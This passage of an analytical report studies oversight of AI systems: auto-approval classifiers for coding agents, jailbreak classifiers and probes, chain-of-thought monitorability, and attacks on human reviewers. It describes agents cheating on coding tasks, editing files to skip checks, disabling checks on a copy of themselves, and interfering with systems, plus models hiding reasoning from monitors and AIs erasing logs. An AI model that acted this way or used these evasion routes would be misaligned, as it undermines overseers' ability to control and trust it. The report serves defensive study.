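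OpenAI saw the same habits among users of its coding agent, Codex. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen et al., 2026) reports that a sizable minority of internal users allowed every command beginning with "python". One configuration file let Codex start another copy of itself with the checks off. While building an automated code reviewer, OpenAI had already concluded that a safeguard that is "slow, noisy, or cumbersome will be bypassed".

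This is selection against oversight within a single product. A Claude Code user only has to change a setting to avoid permission prompts, while the stock traders who wanted to avoid risk checks had to find a broker that would let them.

The resulting damage is harder to estimate. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had let the agent act without asking, and in 31 the prompt did not make the effect clear (some reports fall into both groups). The 80 cases are 28% of all the reports, close to the 25% of Claude Code sessions that start without checks. The two figures come from different groups of users, but comparing them provides no evidence that sessions without prompts go wrong much more often.

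Some people who turn off the prompts still watch the agent. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* describes an Anthropic study in which new users fully auto-approved about 20% of sessions, and experienced users more than 40%. The rate at which users interrupted the agent also rose with experience, from 5% to 9%. Experienced users seem to be watching the agent and interrupting it instead of approving each step. That can work well for slow mistakes, but a person can't interrupt a deletion that takes a tenth of a second.

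### What happens to a command in auto mode

Anthropic released auto mode as a preview in March 2026. A second model, which Anthropic calls the classifier, judges risky actions in the user's place. Anthropic's documentation and its engineers' account describe roughly this order:

1. Claude Code applies the user's own rules, which can forbid a command or require a prompt for it. Auto mode suspends rules that would allow almost anything, such as the one for all Python programs.
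2. Reading files and editing files inside the project folder usually go ahead without a check. Version control, which stores earlier versions of a project, makes most such edits easy to undo.
3. Nearly everything else goes to a fast filter, including most shell commands and anything that uses the network. The filter answers only yes or no, and its instructions tell it to block when in doubt.
4. If the filter flags an action, the classifier examines it again and reasons through the decision before answering. If the answer is still to block, the agent learns why and usually looks for a safer way to continue.

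After three blocked actions in a row, or 20 in one session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user for permission. This keeps an agent from trying one forbidden route after another until one works.

The classifier sees the user's messages and the agent's commands. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent cannot talk the classifier into a bad decision, for instance by claiming the user has already agreed. Other monitors do read a model's reasoning. Anthropic also removes the output of commands, which keeps hostile text in a web page from reaching the classifier. A separate program scans the output for signs of prompt injection before the agent reads it.

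The classifier loses some useful context this way. If the agent tries to cancel a job called "abc123" and the user has never mentioned that name, the classifier can't tell whether the agent looked it up or invented it. When Anthropic included the explanations and outputs, the classifier got worse at spotting actions that went too far. When it saw only the commands, it missed the fewest dangerous actions but blocked actions users had plainly asked for.

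The same command can be helpful or harmful depending on what the user intended. If a user asks an agent to "clean up old branches", the agent might delete branches from a server that the whole team uses. The classifier should block this because the request was vague enough that the user may have meant only the copies on their own machine, and the deletion is hard to reverse.

### Fewer false alarms, more misses

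In March 2026, Anthropic published test results for the filter alone and for both stages together. The tests used 10,000 ordinary actions by its employees' agents, 52 real actions that had gone beyond what an employee wanted, and 1,000 simulated attempts to leak data.

| Check | Harmless actions blocked | Real overreaching actions missed | Simulated leaks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast filter alone | 8.5% | 6.6% | 1.8% |
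| Filter, then reasoning | 0.4% | 17% | 5.7% |

The reasoning stage receives only the actions that the filter has blocked, so it can only reverse blocks, which reduces false alarms but risks more misses. The figures imply that it reversed about 95% of the mistaken blocks and about 11% of the correct blocks on real overreaching actions.

Suppose that ten out of 10,000 actions are harmful, the same rate as in the break-even example. The filter alone would catch about nine of them and block about 850 harmless actions. With the second stage, the check would catch about eight and block 40 harmless ones. Missing one more harmful action to avoid some 800 false alarms is probably worthwhile, because a user who faced 850 needless blocks would soon turn the check off, and it would then catch nothing.

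The 17% miss rate is a rough estimate because it is based on only 52 actions, and the true rate could plausibly be from about 9% to 30%. The sample also leaves out actions that nobody noticed, because Anthropic collected it from sessions where an employee refused the action or someone flagged it later.

In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had detected the danger but wrongly inferred that the user had consented. For example, a request to "clean up the PR" (a pull request, or proposed code change) doesn't give the agent permission to force-push, which can overwrite other people's work. Anthropic said it had not found a change to the instructions that fixed this problem without doing more harm than good.

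Anthropic also wrote that auto mode is "arguably a regression" for anyone who reviews every action carefully. The case for making it the default therefore depends on how carefully people review actions in practice.

### The planted commands

That was the purpose of Anthropic's study with 1,053 paid testers, in which people refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands and auto mode blocked 89%. The testers knew that someone was evaluating them but not that the study was about permission prompts. (Approving a planted command did no harm, because only the text of the prompt had changed.)

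Anthropic also reported that auto mode blocked 800 commands that a person had approved, while people refused only six that auto mode allowed. Those six were about 5% of the 116 commands that auto mode missed. If either the person or auto mode could have stopped a command, the combined catch rate would have been 89.6%, barely higher than auto mode's alone. For commands like these, keeping the prompt alongside auto mode would add almost no protection.

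Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after they had seen 50 or more prompts. This drop is consistent with approval fatigue, but each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the figures compare different people rather than the same person early and late. Testers who click quickly also reach their fiftieth prompt sooner, which could account for some of the drop.

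Fatigue within a session can't be the main reason testers caught so few dangerous commands, because they approved about 83% of them even near the start. Some may have brought a habit of clicking "yes" from their normal work. Others may have reasonably judged that deleting everything in a disposable test environment would hurt nobody.

This is the study's most serious weakness, but people guarding their own projects would have to do more than six times as well to match auto mode. A careful engineer might manage that, but the average user probably wouldn't, partly because so many have turned the prompts off. If a quarter of sessions have no prompts and dangerous commands are spread evenly across sessions, users who caught every one in the remaining sessions would still stop only 75% of dangerous commands. Auto mode can improve on that only if the people who bypass the prompts are willing to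 use it.

Anthropic, which commissioned the study, did not report how many harmless commands auto mode blocked in the same sessions, and a check that blocked everything would have scored 100%. Auto mode is unlikely to have scored well just by blocking too many commands, since its false-alarm rate in March was 0.4%, but that figure comes from an earlier version. Auto mode still very likely catches more blatant mistakes than users who routinely click through permission prompts.

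### Serious harm in real sessions

Anthropic's other comparison used real work from May and June 2026. The company started with sessions that its safety systems had flagged, only from accounts that had agreed to share data. A model scored each session for the severity of any harm and for how explicitly the user had requested the action. A severity of 7 out of 10 meant something like deleting rows from a live database. Harm at that level or above that the user had not explicitly requested occurred in 6.3% of sessions with manual approval and 2.4% of auto mode sessions.

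Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. Vorwerck (2026), in *Running auto mode in production*, describes an engineer at the payroll company Gusto who leaves auto mode and checks each action himself when he works on live cloud systems. If many people do this, manual sessions will contain more serious accidents even if manual approval is safer. Auto mode sessions may also run longer, which would bias the comparison in the other direction by giving the agent more chances to do harm.

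The percentages also depend on how many sessions the safety systems flagged. Suppose, with invented numbers, that users ran 10,000 sessions in each mode and that six in each group caused serious harm. If the systems flagged 95 manual sessions and 250 auto mode sessions, the rates among flagged sessions would be

6 / 95 ≈ 6.3%

6 / 250 = 2.4%

These figures are identical to Anthropic's, although in this example both modes are equally safe. Anthropic could settle this point by publishing the rate of serious harm among all sessions in each mode. Without those rates, the comparison only weakly supports auto mode, and the study with the testers is much better evidence.

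### Ambiguous requests and hostile text

Independent researchers found much worse results on harder cases. *Measuring the Permission Gate* (Ji, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested Claude Code on tasks in which the user's goal was clear but the permitted scope was not. Auto mode missed about four-fifths of the actions that exceeded the permitted scope. One reason was that edits to project files skip the classifier, and these edits made up more than a third of the actions that changed something. When the agent lacked the usual command for a job, it sometimes edited a file to get the same effect. But the classifier also missed most of the overreaching actions that it did examine.

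Ji and colleagues deliberately made their tasks ambiguous, so their miss rate is weak evidence about everyday use. They also tested the version available in April. Their result still fits Anthropic's account of the March misses. The classifier is good at recognising a dangerous command but worse at working out what a person has agreed to. Prompts have an advantage here because users know what they meant. Anthropic's study can't show whether tired users would use that knowledge, because all the planted commands were clearly dangerous.

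Attacks are another hard case. Apollo Research, an AI safety company, inserted artificial attacks into records of real coding sessions. Anthropic strengthened the classifier in response, and its miss rate across all the attacks fell from 12% to 7%. The classifier also missed fewer of the attacks that Anthropic had never seen. None of 720 prompt injection attempts by another company, Trajectory Labs, succeeded against any of three Claude models in auto mode.

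The second result is weak evidence about auto mode itself, because almost all the resistance came from the models. With no permission checks, only 0.09% of the same attacks succeeded against Anthropic's latest models. OpenAI's equivalent check had a clearer effect, cutting the success rate of attacks on one of its models from 19% to 5.8%.

Simon Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI tools, accepted that confirmation fatigue is real but wanted more independent evidence about prompt injection. He imagined a malicious software package whose instructions tell the agent to download "model files" before running the tests. The command looks like normal setup, but the program it runs could steal the user's data. He doubted that any version of auto mode could stop this. Limiting what the agent can access would work better, because an attacker who tricked the agent could then steal less.

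### How oversight wears people down

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue that better checks are only part of the answer because the design of agents itself undermines oversight. An agent's user has to pursue a goal while judging whether each step is safe, remembering the overall plan, and keeping up with text that the agent produces faster than anyone can read. People make routine decisions quickly and by habit, and they don't easily switch to careful analysis when one dangerous request appears among many harmless ones. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi write that "oversight degrades the overseer", both for these reasons and because users lose skill when they seldom do the work themselves.

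Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. AI companies often train and evaluate their systems using people's approval. A tired user may approve a plan because its summary sounds confident. If the company counts that approval as a success, the next model may learn to write summaries that people approve without thinking. Mitchell and colleagues present this as a risk and have not measured it. A simpler version of the mistake already occurs wherever a product turns a tired user's click on "don't ask again" into a permanent rule. Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners and surveyed another 115 for *Let the Agent Do It?*, and advised against treating repeated approvals as a stable preference.

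Evidence from outside Anthropic also suggests that reviewers become less careful. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) followed 400 people who repeatedly reviewed agent-written code, covering 11,429 reviews in public projects. The overall approval rate rose from 30.1% in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8% in the second half. Comments per review fell by 22% from reviewers' earliest reviews to their latest. Approval of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general.

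The agents may have improved in the meantime, which would make it reasonable to approve more and comment less. Yu and colleagues had no direct measure of code quality, so they could not rule this out. The approval rate was still far below the 97% for permission prompts. Reviewing code may hold people's attention better because reviewers see a complete piece of work and often have something to say about it.

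This fits one of the remedies that Mitchell and colleagues propose, which is to let the agent finish a logical unit of work and then show the whole batch for review. It would mean fewer decisions with more information in each. But someone has to review the batch before any irreversible step, or it becomes after-the-fact review. Their other proposals include:

- asking users to write down their own view before they see the agent's recommendation;
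- planting known errors to find out whether reviewers are still paying attention, and giving them a break or more training if they miss too many;
- rotating people between tasks, and having them regularly do some work without AI;
- giving the job of approval to someone who does not benefit from a "yes".

Planted errors seem especially promising, since Anthropic's study used essentially the same method and found a problem that the approval rate alone could not reveal. An employer could run such tests continuously, though employees might reasonably see them as surveillance. Breaks alone look less promising, because even if they had restored every tester's alertness to its level at the start of a session, people would still have missed about 83% of the planted commands. A separate approver might have helped at MF Global, where Dooley's supervisor was recovering his loan from Dooley's commissions.

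Mitchell and colleagues also favor setting limits in advance, but people may not write good ones. Salerno and colleagues describe an experiment by Yan in which 113 participants supervised a simulated day of an agent's actions. The policies participants wrote blocked less overreach than either approving each action or using an automated reviewer.

Mitchell and colleagues argue that an agent acts, whereas a search engine only returns results for someone to evaluate. This is their answer to the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They also admit that users may dislike systems that make them think harder. This is a serious obstacle, because a company that adds pauses and questions will look slow beside one that removes them, and its customers can switch the pauses off or leave. Employers have more power here than software makers because they can set the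 same rules for all their staff.

Auto mode instead asks people to judge less often. The prompts that remain may get more attention because they are rare. But they appear after the classifier has blocked several actions, so the user must judge a suspicious request, perhaps after hours of not following the work. Anthropic's testers saw prompts constantly, so their results don't show how well people judge such rare prompts.

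### The new default and its competitors

On August 14, 2026, auto mode became the default for new Claude Code sessions on the Pro, Max, Ultra and Team plans. Anthropic had stopped charging customers on those plans for the classifier a week earlier. By late November, auto mode was the starting mode for interactive sessions on every plan, according to Anthropic's documentation. Organisations that have set up Claude Code to comply with HIPAA, the US health privacy law, still start in manual mode. Users can switch back to manual approval, and employers can turn auto mode off. On enterprise and pay-per-use accounts, separate calls to the classifier can still count toward usage, so those customers have a small reason to avoid auto mode.

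Auto mode also encourages Claude to keep working without stopping to ask clarifying questions. This saves time, but a clarifying question is an easy way to resolve the kind of ambiguity that the classifier handles badly.

Anthropic's customers gain a lot of speed. Vorwerck reports that Claude now works nine times as long between interruptions as it did under the old default. An engineer at Nuro, a self-driving technology company, started an agent at 10 p.m. and found three finished proposals in the morning. Anthropic also says that auto mode users on its Team and Enterprise plans submit about 25% more pull requests, though this may be because the most productive teams adopted it first. Given these gains, a company that kept asking about every command would probably lose customers or find them bypassing the prompts.

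OpenAI released a similar mode for Codex, called Auto-review, in April 2026. Codex normally works inside a sandbox, and a separate agent reviews any action that would reach outside it. Trębacz and colleagues illustrate this with 10,000 actions inside OpenAI. Of these, 9,280 stayed in the sandbox and 720 went to the reviewer, which approved 713. Codex found a safer route after four of the seven refusals, and only three actions reached a person. In manual mode, all 720 would have interrupted someone. The reviewer caught 90.3% of artificial examples of agents going too far.

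The coding tool Cursor made its own version, Auto-review, the default for new users. Gomes and McPeak explain in *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review* that they chose a small, fast model because each check delays the action. It blocks about 4% of the actions it reviews, and about 7% of conversations involve at least one interruption. Unlike Anthropic's classifier, it can open files before deciding, so it can see what "python script.py" would run. But an attacker who controls that file can then get text to the reviewer as well as the agent. To keep such text out, Anthropic gave its classifier less of this information.

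OpenAI's engineers warn that their reviewer does not guarantee security, because testers have tricked it into approving commands. It is also not meant to protect against a model that deliberately hides its intentions. Such a model could make a harmful request look innocent, or do damage inside the sandbox, where the reviewer doesn't check its actions.

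## Automated monitors for AI models

Claude Code's auto mode and Codex's Auto-review check what an agent is about to do. AI companies also monitor the models themselves. Some monitors screen what users send to a model and what it sends back, while others read the reasoning a model writes before it answers. Screening has become far cheaper since 2025. Written reasoning has become less reliable as evidence because newer models can solve harder problems without it.

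### Screening requests and answers

AI companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, such as requests for help with a chemical weapon. Users sometimes get around this training with a jailbreak, a way of wording a request so that the model answers anyway. A classifier is a separate program that reads the exchange and stops it if it looks harmful.

Anthropic trains its classifiers on artificial examples based on a written list of rules it calls a constitution. According to *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), the first version of these classifiers added 23.7% to the computing needed to run the model. It also refused an extra 0.38% of a random sample of 5,000 conversations with Claude. The added computing was the bigger problem, since it was more than twice the 10% that Jan Leike had thought might be prohibitive.

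Leike later joined Anthropic and co-wrote *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026), which describes a system that uses much less compute than its predecessor. The older design had one classifier for the user's request and another for the model's answer, and each could miss harm that was obvious only when the two were read together. The researchers first replaced the pair with a single "exchange" classifier that reads the answer alongside the request. It was harder to fool but used 50% more compute.

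They then put a smaller classifier in front, at about a third of the cost of the large one. It screens everything and passes the suspicious exchanges, about 10%, to the large classifier. (Auto mode's two-stage check works in a similar way.) If the large classifier costs one unit per exchange, screening 100 exchanges costs

100 × ⅓ + 10 × 1 ≈ 43 units

instead of 100. Newer, better-optimised software saved more. In the final version, the researchers replaced the small classifier with a probe, a simple detector that reads the model's internal signals.

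| System | Computing, compared with the older design | Serious vulnerabilities that testers found | Share of real requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 100% | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

If the older design still added 23.7% to the cost of running a model, the final version would add about 0.8%. At that price, a company would have little reason to drop the check to save money. The classifier also reads the answer in batches as the model writes it, so users don't have to wait for a check of the finished text.

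The improvement in refusals is smaller than it first appears. Cunningham and colleagues compare the final design's refusal rate of 0.05% with the 2025 rate of 0.38%, but the older design refused only 0.073% of requests in their own comparison. The version with two classifiers refused fewer requests than the final one. These rates also include correct refusals, so they don't show how many harmless users the system turned away.

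The evidence on security is weaker than the evidence on cost. A jailbreak counted as a serious vulnerability if it got detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions. Testers found one in 198,000 attempts. If the final system were exactly as easy to break as the older design, they would have found about 3.7 on average, with a 12% chance of finding one or none, so the low count could be partly luck. But nobody found a jailbreak that got answers to all eight questions in about 1,700 hours of testing, so the cheaper system doesn't seem to be much less secure.

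### Why a probe costs so little

As a language model processes each token, it computes thousands of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each activation by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability that the exchange is harmful. Engineers set the weights by training the probe on labelled examples. The model computes the activations anyway, so the probe adds only its own arithmetic.

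Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google. They count its layers (the successive stages of its computation) and the activations in each:

Probe: 2 × 46 layers × 4,096 activations ≈ 377,000 operations per token

Separate small classifier: 2 × 4 billion parameters = 8 billion operations per token

The separate classifier uses about 21,000 times as much computation as the probe. The probe has to judge an answer before it is complete, and a false alarm on a single word could stop a harmless answer halfway. To prevent this, the researchers trained the probe on scores averaged over 16 tokens, so that it would respond to sustained signs of harm.

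In Anthropic's final system, the probe sends about 5.5% of traffic to a larger classifier, and the decision gives roughly equal weight to the probe and the classifier. This works better than combining two classifiers because a probe and a classifier tend to make different mistakes. A probe works only with the model whose activations it was trained on, so the company must train a new one for each model. Customers and regulators can't build their own probes unless the company gives them access to those activations.

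### Google's probes for Gemini

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) tried to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. These requests are hard to identify because people who defend computers ask many of the same questions as people who attack them. Google could have another language model read every request, but if that model were as capable as Gemini, the check might double the cost of each answer. The probe Google chose cost less than a ten-thousandth as much to run as a language model and did nearly as well overall.

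| Result | Simple probe | Google's chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash as the monitor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests flagged | 1.05% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Attacks missed in short prompts | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
| Attacks missed in very long prompts | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks missed when spread over several messages | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

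The simple probe failed on long prompts because it averaged its score over the whole text. Google's long prompts contained about 900,000 tokens, so a harmful request of 90 tokens would make up 0.01% of the average. The probe Google chose scores stretches of ten tokens and uses the highest score. Training a probe on long prompts was another option, but it was 22 times as expensive.

False alarms remain a problem. At a hypothetical rate of one attack per 10,000 coding requests, a million requests would include 100 attacks. The chosen probe would catch about 91 of them and flag about 7,000 harmless requests. Google took this problem into account when it set the probe's threshold, counting a false alarm on an ordinary request as ten times as bad as a missed attack.

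A cheap probe can also decide which requests need a closer look. In Google's combined system, the probe clears requests with low scores, flags those with high scores and sends the uncertain ones to a language model. This system made slightly fewer errors than Gemini 2.5 Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, though only the saving exceeded the margin of uncertainty. The lower cost implies that the language model read only about one request in 50. Google has since deployed probes on Gemini, although Kramár and colleagues warn that the probes offer little extra protection against attackers who adapt to them.

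### Reading a model's reasoning

A classifier can recognise a dangerous request but may not reveal why a model chose its answer. The model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering, sometimes does. Hashim (2026), in *What's neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*, explains that a model can do only a limited amount of computation in one step, so on a hard problem it writes down an intermediate result and uses that text as input for the next step. Because the model uses this text to work out its answer, the text is useful evidence of what the model is doing.

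Guan, Wang and colleagues, in *Monitoring Monitorability*, tested how much a second model could learn from this text. In one test, OpenAI gave models coding tasks that nobody could complete honestly, so a model that passed must have cheated. The monitor then had to spot the cheating. OpenAI multiplied the share of bad behaviour that the monitor caught by the share of good behaviour that it correctly left alone. A monitor that caught 90% and wrongly flagged 5% would score

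0.90 × 0.95 = 0.855

A coin toss would score 0.25, and a monitor that flagged everything would score zero. Across 13 such evaluations, monitors that read only the model's reasoning did far better than those that saw only its actions and answers. Longer reasoning was usually easier to monitor. All the monitors were OpenAI models, so they may have had an advantage in reading other OpenAI models' reasoning.

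Having a monitor read everything is expensive because the monitor is itself a language model. In most of these tests, it was GPT-5 Thinking at high effort. Smaller monitors are cheaper but catch less. The user also has to wait if the monitor reads the reasoning before an action goes ahead. Guan and colleagues said false alarms had not been a serious bottleneck when they monitored OpenAI's own coding agents for deception, but they described this as anecdotal and gave no false-alarm rate.

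Leaving a monitor off can also delay the detection of problems. According to *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026), OpenAI reported that its current reasoning monitor was not running when some of its agents interfered with other systems during an evaluation, and that the monitor would have alerted staff more than a day earlier.

### The monitorability tax

A company may also have to give up some performance to keep a model's reasoning readable. *CoT Monitoring*, published by OpenAI in March 2025, calls this a "monitorability tax". Developers can train a model against a monitor by penalising the plans to cheat that the monitor catches. OpenAI found that a little of this training produced more capable and better-behaved agents, but with too much, the agents kept cheating and stopped mentioning it in their reasoning. The tax here is the improvement that a company forgoes by not training against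 the monitor.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) used the phrase differently, to mean the extra computing needed for a model that is equally capable but easier to monitor. OpenAI trained a family of models, using about 100 times as much computing in the initial training of the largest as in that of the smallest. It then trained them further on the same maths, science and coding tasks, ran each at several levels of reasoning effort, and compared how easy they were to monitor when their test scores were equal.

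A small model that reasoned at length could match a large model that reasoned briefly, and it was easier to monitor because more of its work appeared in the text. But it used more computing in total. OpenAI's announcement gives no single rate for the tax, so the following numbers are invented. A model does roughly two operations per parameter for each token it writes:

Large model: 2 × 100 billion parameters × 1,000 tokens = 200 trillion operations

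Small model: 2 × 20 billion parameters × 10,000 tokens = 400 trillion operations

The tax in this example is 100%. If the small model writes each token five times as fast, its answer still takes twice as long. OpenAI did not include delay in its comparison, but customers would probably notice the delay before any difference in safety.

A company could instead keep computing constant and accept a small loss of ability, since the large model would improve if it also reasoned for longer. The size of this trade-off is uncertain because OpenAI trained each model only once and its medium-sized model did not fit the trend well. OpenAI wrote that accepting the tax "may become necessary" as models improve and the stakes rise, but it did not promise to do so.

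### How reasoning became harder to read

In July 2025, researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other organisations warned in *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni et al., 2025) that readable reasoning might not last. They recommended that developers consider how their decisions would affect it. Training can unintentionally make reasoning less readable. For instance, if a company rewards short reasoning to save computing, the model may learn to leave out steps that a monitor needs. A new architecture could also let a model do more of its work internally, with no text to read.

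The first measurements were fairly reassuring. Guan and colleagues followed two of OpenAI's largest training runs and found that the models became easier to monitor early on and mostly stayed that way, apart from a dip in one run. In March 2026, OpenAI's *Reasoning models struggle to control their chains of thought, and that's good* treated the models' poor control over their reasoning as a safety advantage.

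In tests, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) controlled its reasoning as instructed far more often than two earlier OpenAI models. *Astra is hard to monitor* (Zvi Mowshowitz, 2026) cites the results from Astra's system card, the safety report that OpenAI publishes with a model. With reasoning of 750 to 1,250 tokens, GPT-5.5 Thinking succeeded 1.7% of the time, GPT-5.6 Sol 16.1% and Astra 60.9%. A model with that much control might also be able to leave out whatever a monitor is looking for.

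The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found that Astra could also solve, without any written working, maths problems that would take a strong student about 40 minutes. The limit for earlier models was about six minutes, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网 in *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控？* (2026). After an earlier round of testing, AISI had cautioned that Astra might have seen some of the problems in training, so the improvement may be smaller than it looks.

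OpenAI attributed the decline mainly to greater intelligence. Astra uses a little "recurrent depth", which lets a model do more internal computation before it writes the next token, but OpenAI said this had little effect. Mowshowitz argues that the decline is too steep for greater intelligence alone to explain. OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?* (November 2026) gives some support to both views. Models that were better at predicting text could do more without written reasoning, and so could models with certain architectural changes. Further training could also increase a model's control over what it wrote. OpenAI concluded that its models will become harder to monitor through their reasoning as they improve.

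AISI reached a similar conclusion from its own tests. *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, 2026) reports that several properties monitors depend on are weakening, some faster than the institute expected in May.

Market pressure can select against oversight without anyone deciding to weaken it. Customers want more capable models, and companies save money when a model reaches an answer with less text. Both pressures favour models that leave less for a monitor to read. A company may therefore weaken oversight without realising it, unlike the broker that knowingly dropped its risk checks.

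The loss may be partly reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a training method that encourages a model to keep information about its coming answer in its reasoning. The method restored much of the readability of models that researchers had deliberately made hard to monitor, and it helped probes predict how ordinary models would behave. It has not yet been shown to keep up with the changes in a model like Astra. Monitors that look only at actions reportedly worked better on Astra than on earlier models, so a company that loses written reasoning can still monitor its model to some extent. It would have more trouble detecting a model that deliberately does badly on a test, since the only action to observe is a wrong answer.

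### What the laboratories have promised

OpenAI wrote in Astra's system card that it remained "committed to maintaining monitorability", and warned that similar declines in future models would soon leave it much less confident of detecting misbehaviour. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, said the company's ability to rely on written reasoning was "progressively diminishing". OpenAI has therefore kept its reasoning monitors but is looking for methods to supplement them, including some based on activations.

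To make models easier to compare, OpenAI released many of its monitorability tests in April 2026 and added results to the system cards of several older models. At least one other developer has used the tests. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that Beam matched GLM-5.3-Flash on several of them. Google DeepMind has published a cheaper measure. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Emmons, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to judge whether a person could follow the reasoning and whether it contains everything needed to reach the answer.

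OpenAI tries not to reward or penalise the content of a model's reasoning directly, but it found that it had accidentally done so while training some models. It investigated and concluded that the mistake probably had little effect on monitorability. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* judged that OpenAI's evidence removed about 80% of the concern that the incident would otherwise have caused.

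Outsiders often can't check a model's monitorability for themselves. Guan and colleagues had to leave Google's Gemini 2.5 and 3 and Anthropic's Claude 4 models out of their comparison because those models showed outside developers only summaries of their reasoning. Regulators may learn more. *Astra appears to think without showing its work* (Constantin, 2026) says the EU's code of practice for AI models has companies send the EU's AI Office the reports that Korbak and colleagues wanted. A filing can expose a decline in monitorability, but it doesn't stop a company from releasing the model. Pachocki has warned of a race into unmonitorability, and a company that alone kept its models monitorable would be slower or more expensive than its rivals.

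### Attacks on reviewers, interfaces and logs

Companies often have a person review the cases that an automated monitor flags, which gives attackers another target. *Secure Human Oversight of AI* (Ditz, Lazar and colleagues, 2025) analyzes this risk by treating human oversight as a computer application. It maps where information enters and leaves the application, who can overrule whom, and what an attacker could do at each point.

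Reviewers need more power than ordinary users because they must be able to stop or correct the AI system. This makes their passwords especially valuable. An intruder who steals one can give orders as the reviewer, and the system's records will show the reviewer's name. Reviewers also need four things to do their job, and an attacker has to remove only one of them:

| What a reviewer needs | How an attacker could take it away |
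|---|---|
| An understanding of what the AI system is doing | Disable the software that helps the reviewer interpret its behaviour |
| The power to intervene | Flood the reviewer's network with traffic so that commands don't get through |
| Control over their own actions | Threaten the reviewer, or steal their password and act in their name |
| The right motives | Offer a bribe |

The connection between the AI system and its reviewers is another weak point, because an eavesdropper could learn how the oversight works. The review software may also hold private information. For example, a reviewer who checks an AI system's medical advice might need to see patients' records, so a break-in could harm patients even if the AI system worked perfectly.

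Logs are supposed to expose such attacks afterwards, but a bribed reviewer who can edit the logs, or an AI system with permission to change its own records, can remove the evidence. The intruders at Vodafone Greece similarly turned off the logging of their commands.

Ditz and colleagues analysed a general model of oversight rather than real break-ins, so their results can't show how often these attacks happen or whether they do more harm than reviewers prevent. They identify what belongs in *a*, the harm from exposure to attack in the break-even condition, but don't estimate its size. One defence they recommend is software that monitors the network for intruders, but this software needs broad access of its own, as SolarWinds' product did. Storing the logs where neither the reviewers nor the AI system can change them would add much less exposure.

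## Which controls survived, and what their designs have in common

Few operators in the eight cases gave up oversight completely. Most changed the channel, and some kept it after it had stopped working well.

| Oversight channel | Main cost | Who pushed against it | Who bore the harm of losing it | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk checks on stock orders | Delay | Fast traders and the brokers competing for them | Brokers, then the wider market | The SEC required the checks, and vendors made them faster |
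| Radio link to attack drones | Exposure to jamming | The enemy | Civilians near the target | Cables replaced many radio links; some drones now fly without a pilot |
| Coded locks on nuclear weapons | Weapons that might not work in a war | Generals | Potentially everyone | Survived, though the Minuteman locks may have done little before 1977 |
| Wiretap ports | An opening for intruders | Security researchers, privacy groups and customers who chose encrypted apps | Victims of crimes that wiretaps help to solve | The ports remain, but encryption makes many messages unreadable |
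| Monitoring inside company networks | Deep access that intruders or faults can exploit | Internet standards engineers, who opposed one method | The monitored company and its customers | That method lost ground; most customers kept their monitoring products |
| Robotaxis' remote confirmations | Queues during a blackout | Waymo, after its cars blocked streets | Passengers and other road users | Waymo's cars ask less often in regional blackouts |
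| Permission prompts in coding agents | Waiting and interruptions | Users | Users, their employers and their customers | An automated check replaced most prompts by default |
| Monitors for AI models | Computing and lost performance | Customers and developers who want faster, more capable models | Users and the public | Screening became much cheaper; written reasoning became less informative |

### Why the outcomes differ

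Under the break-even condition, an operator keeps a channel when the operator's share of the prevented harm (s · p · r · H) exceeds the combined burden of running the channel, waiting for it and exposing it to attack (c + d + a). Companies that monitor their own networks bear a large share of the harm (a high s), since an intruder mostly harms the company it breaks into. Most of them kept Orion and Falcon even after those products had caused serious damage. Russia bears almost none of the harm to civilians in Kyiv, so it had no such reason to keep a pilot watching.

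Delay explains some of the other outcomes. The nuclear locks caused no delays in peacetime, whereas the delay from checking stock orders could determine who got a trade, and Waymo cars waiting for confirmation could block a street.

Permission prompts failed because their catch rate, r, was so low. At the 13.6% rate from Anthropic's experiment, the channel in the worked example prevents $1.36 of harm per request but costs $3.50. Society therefore loses $2.14 on each request and would be no worse off without the channel, even if nothing replaced it. A check in this example has to catch at least 35% of harmful actions to be worth its cost. A check that caught only 13.6% would be worth its cost if the average harmful action cost more than about $26,000.

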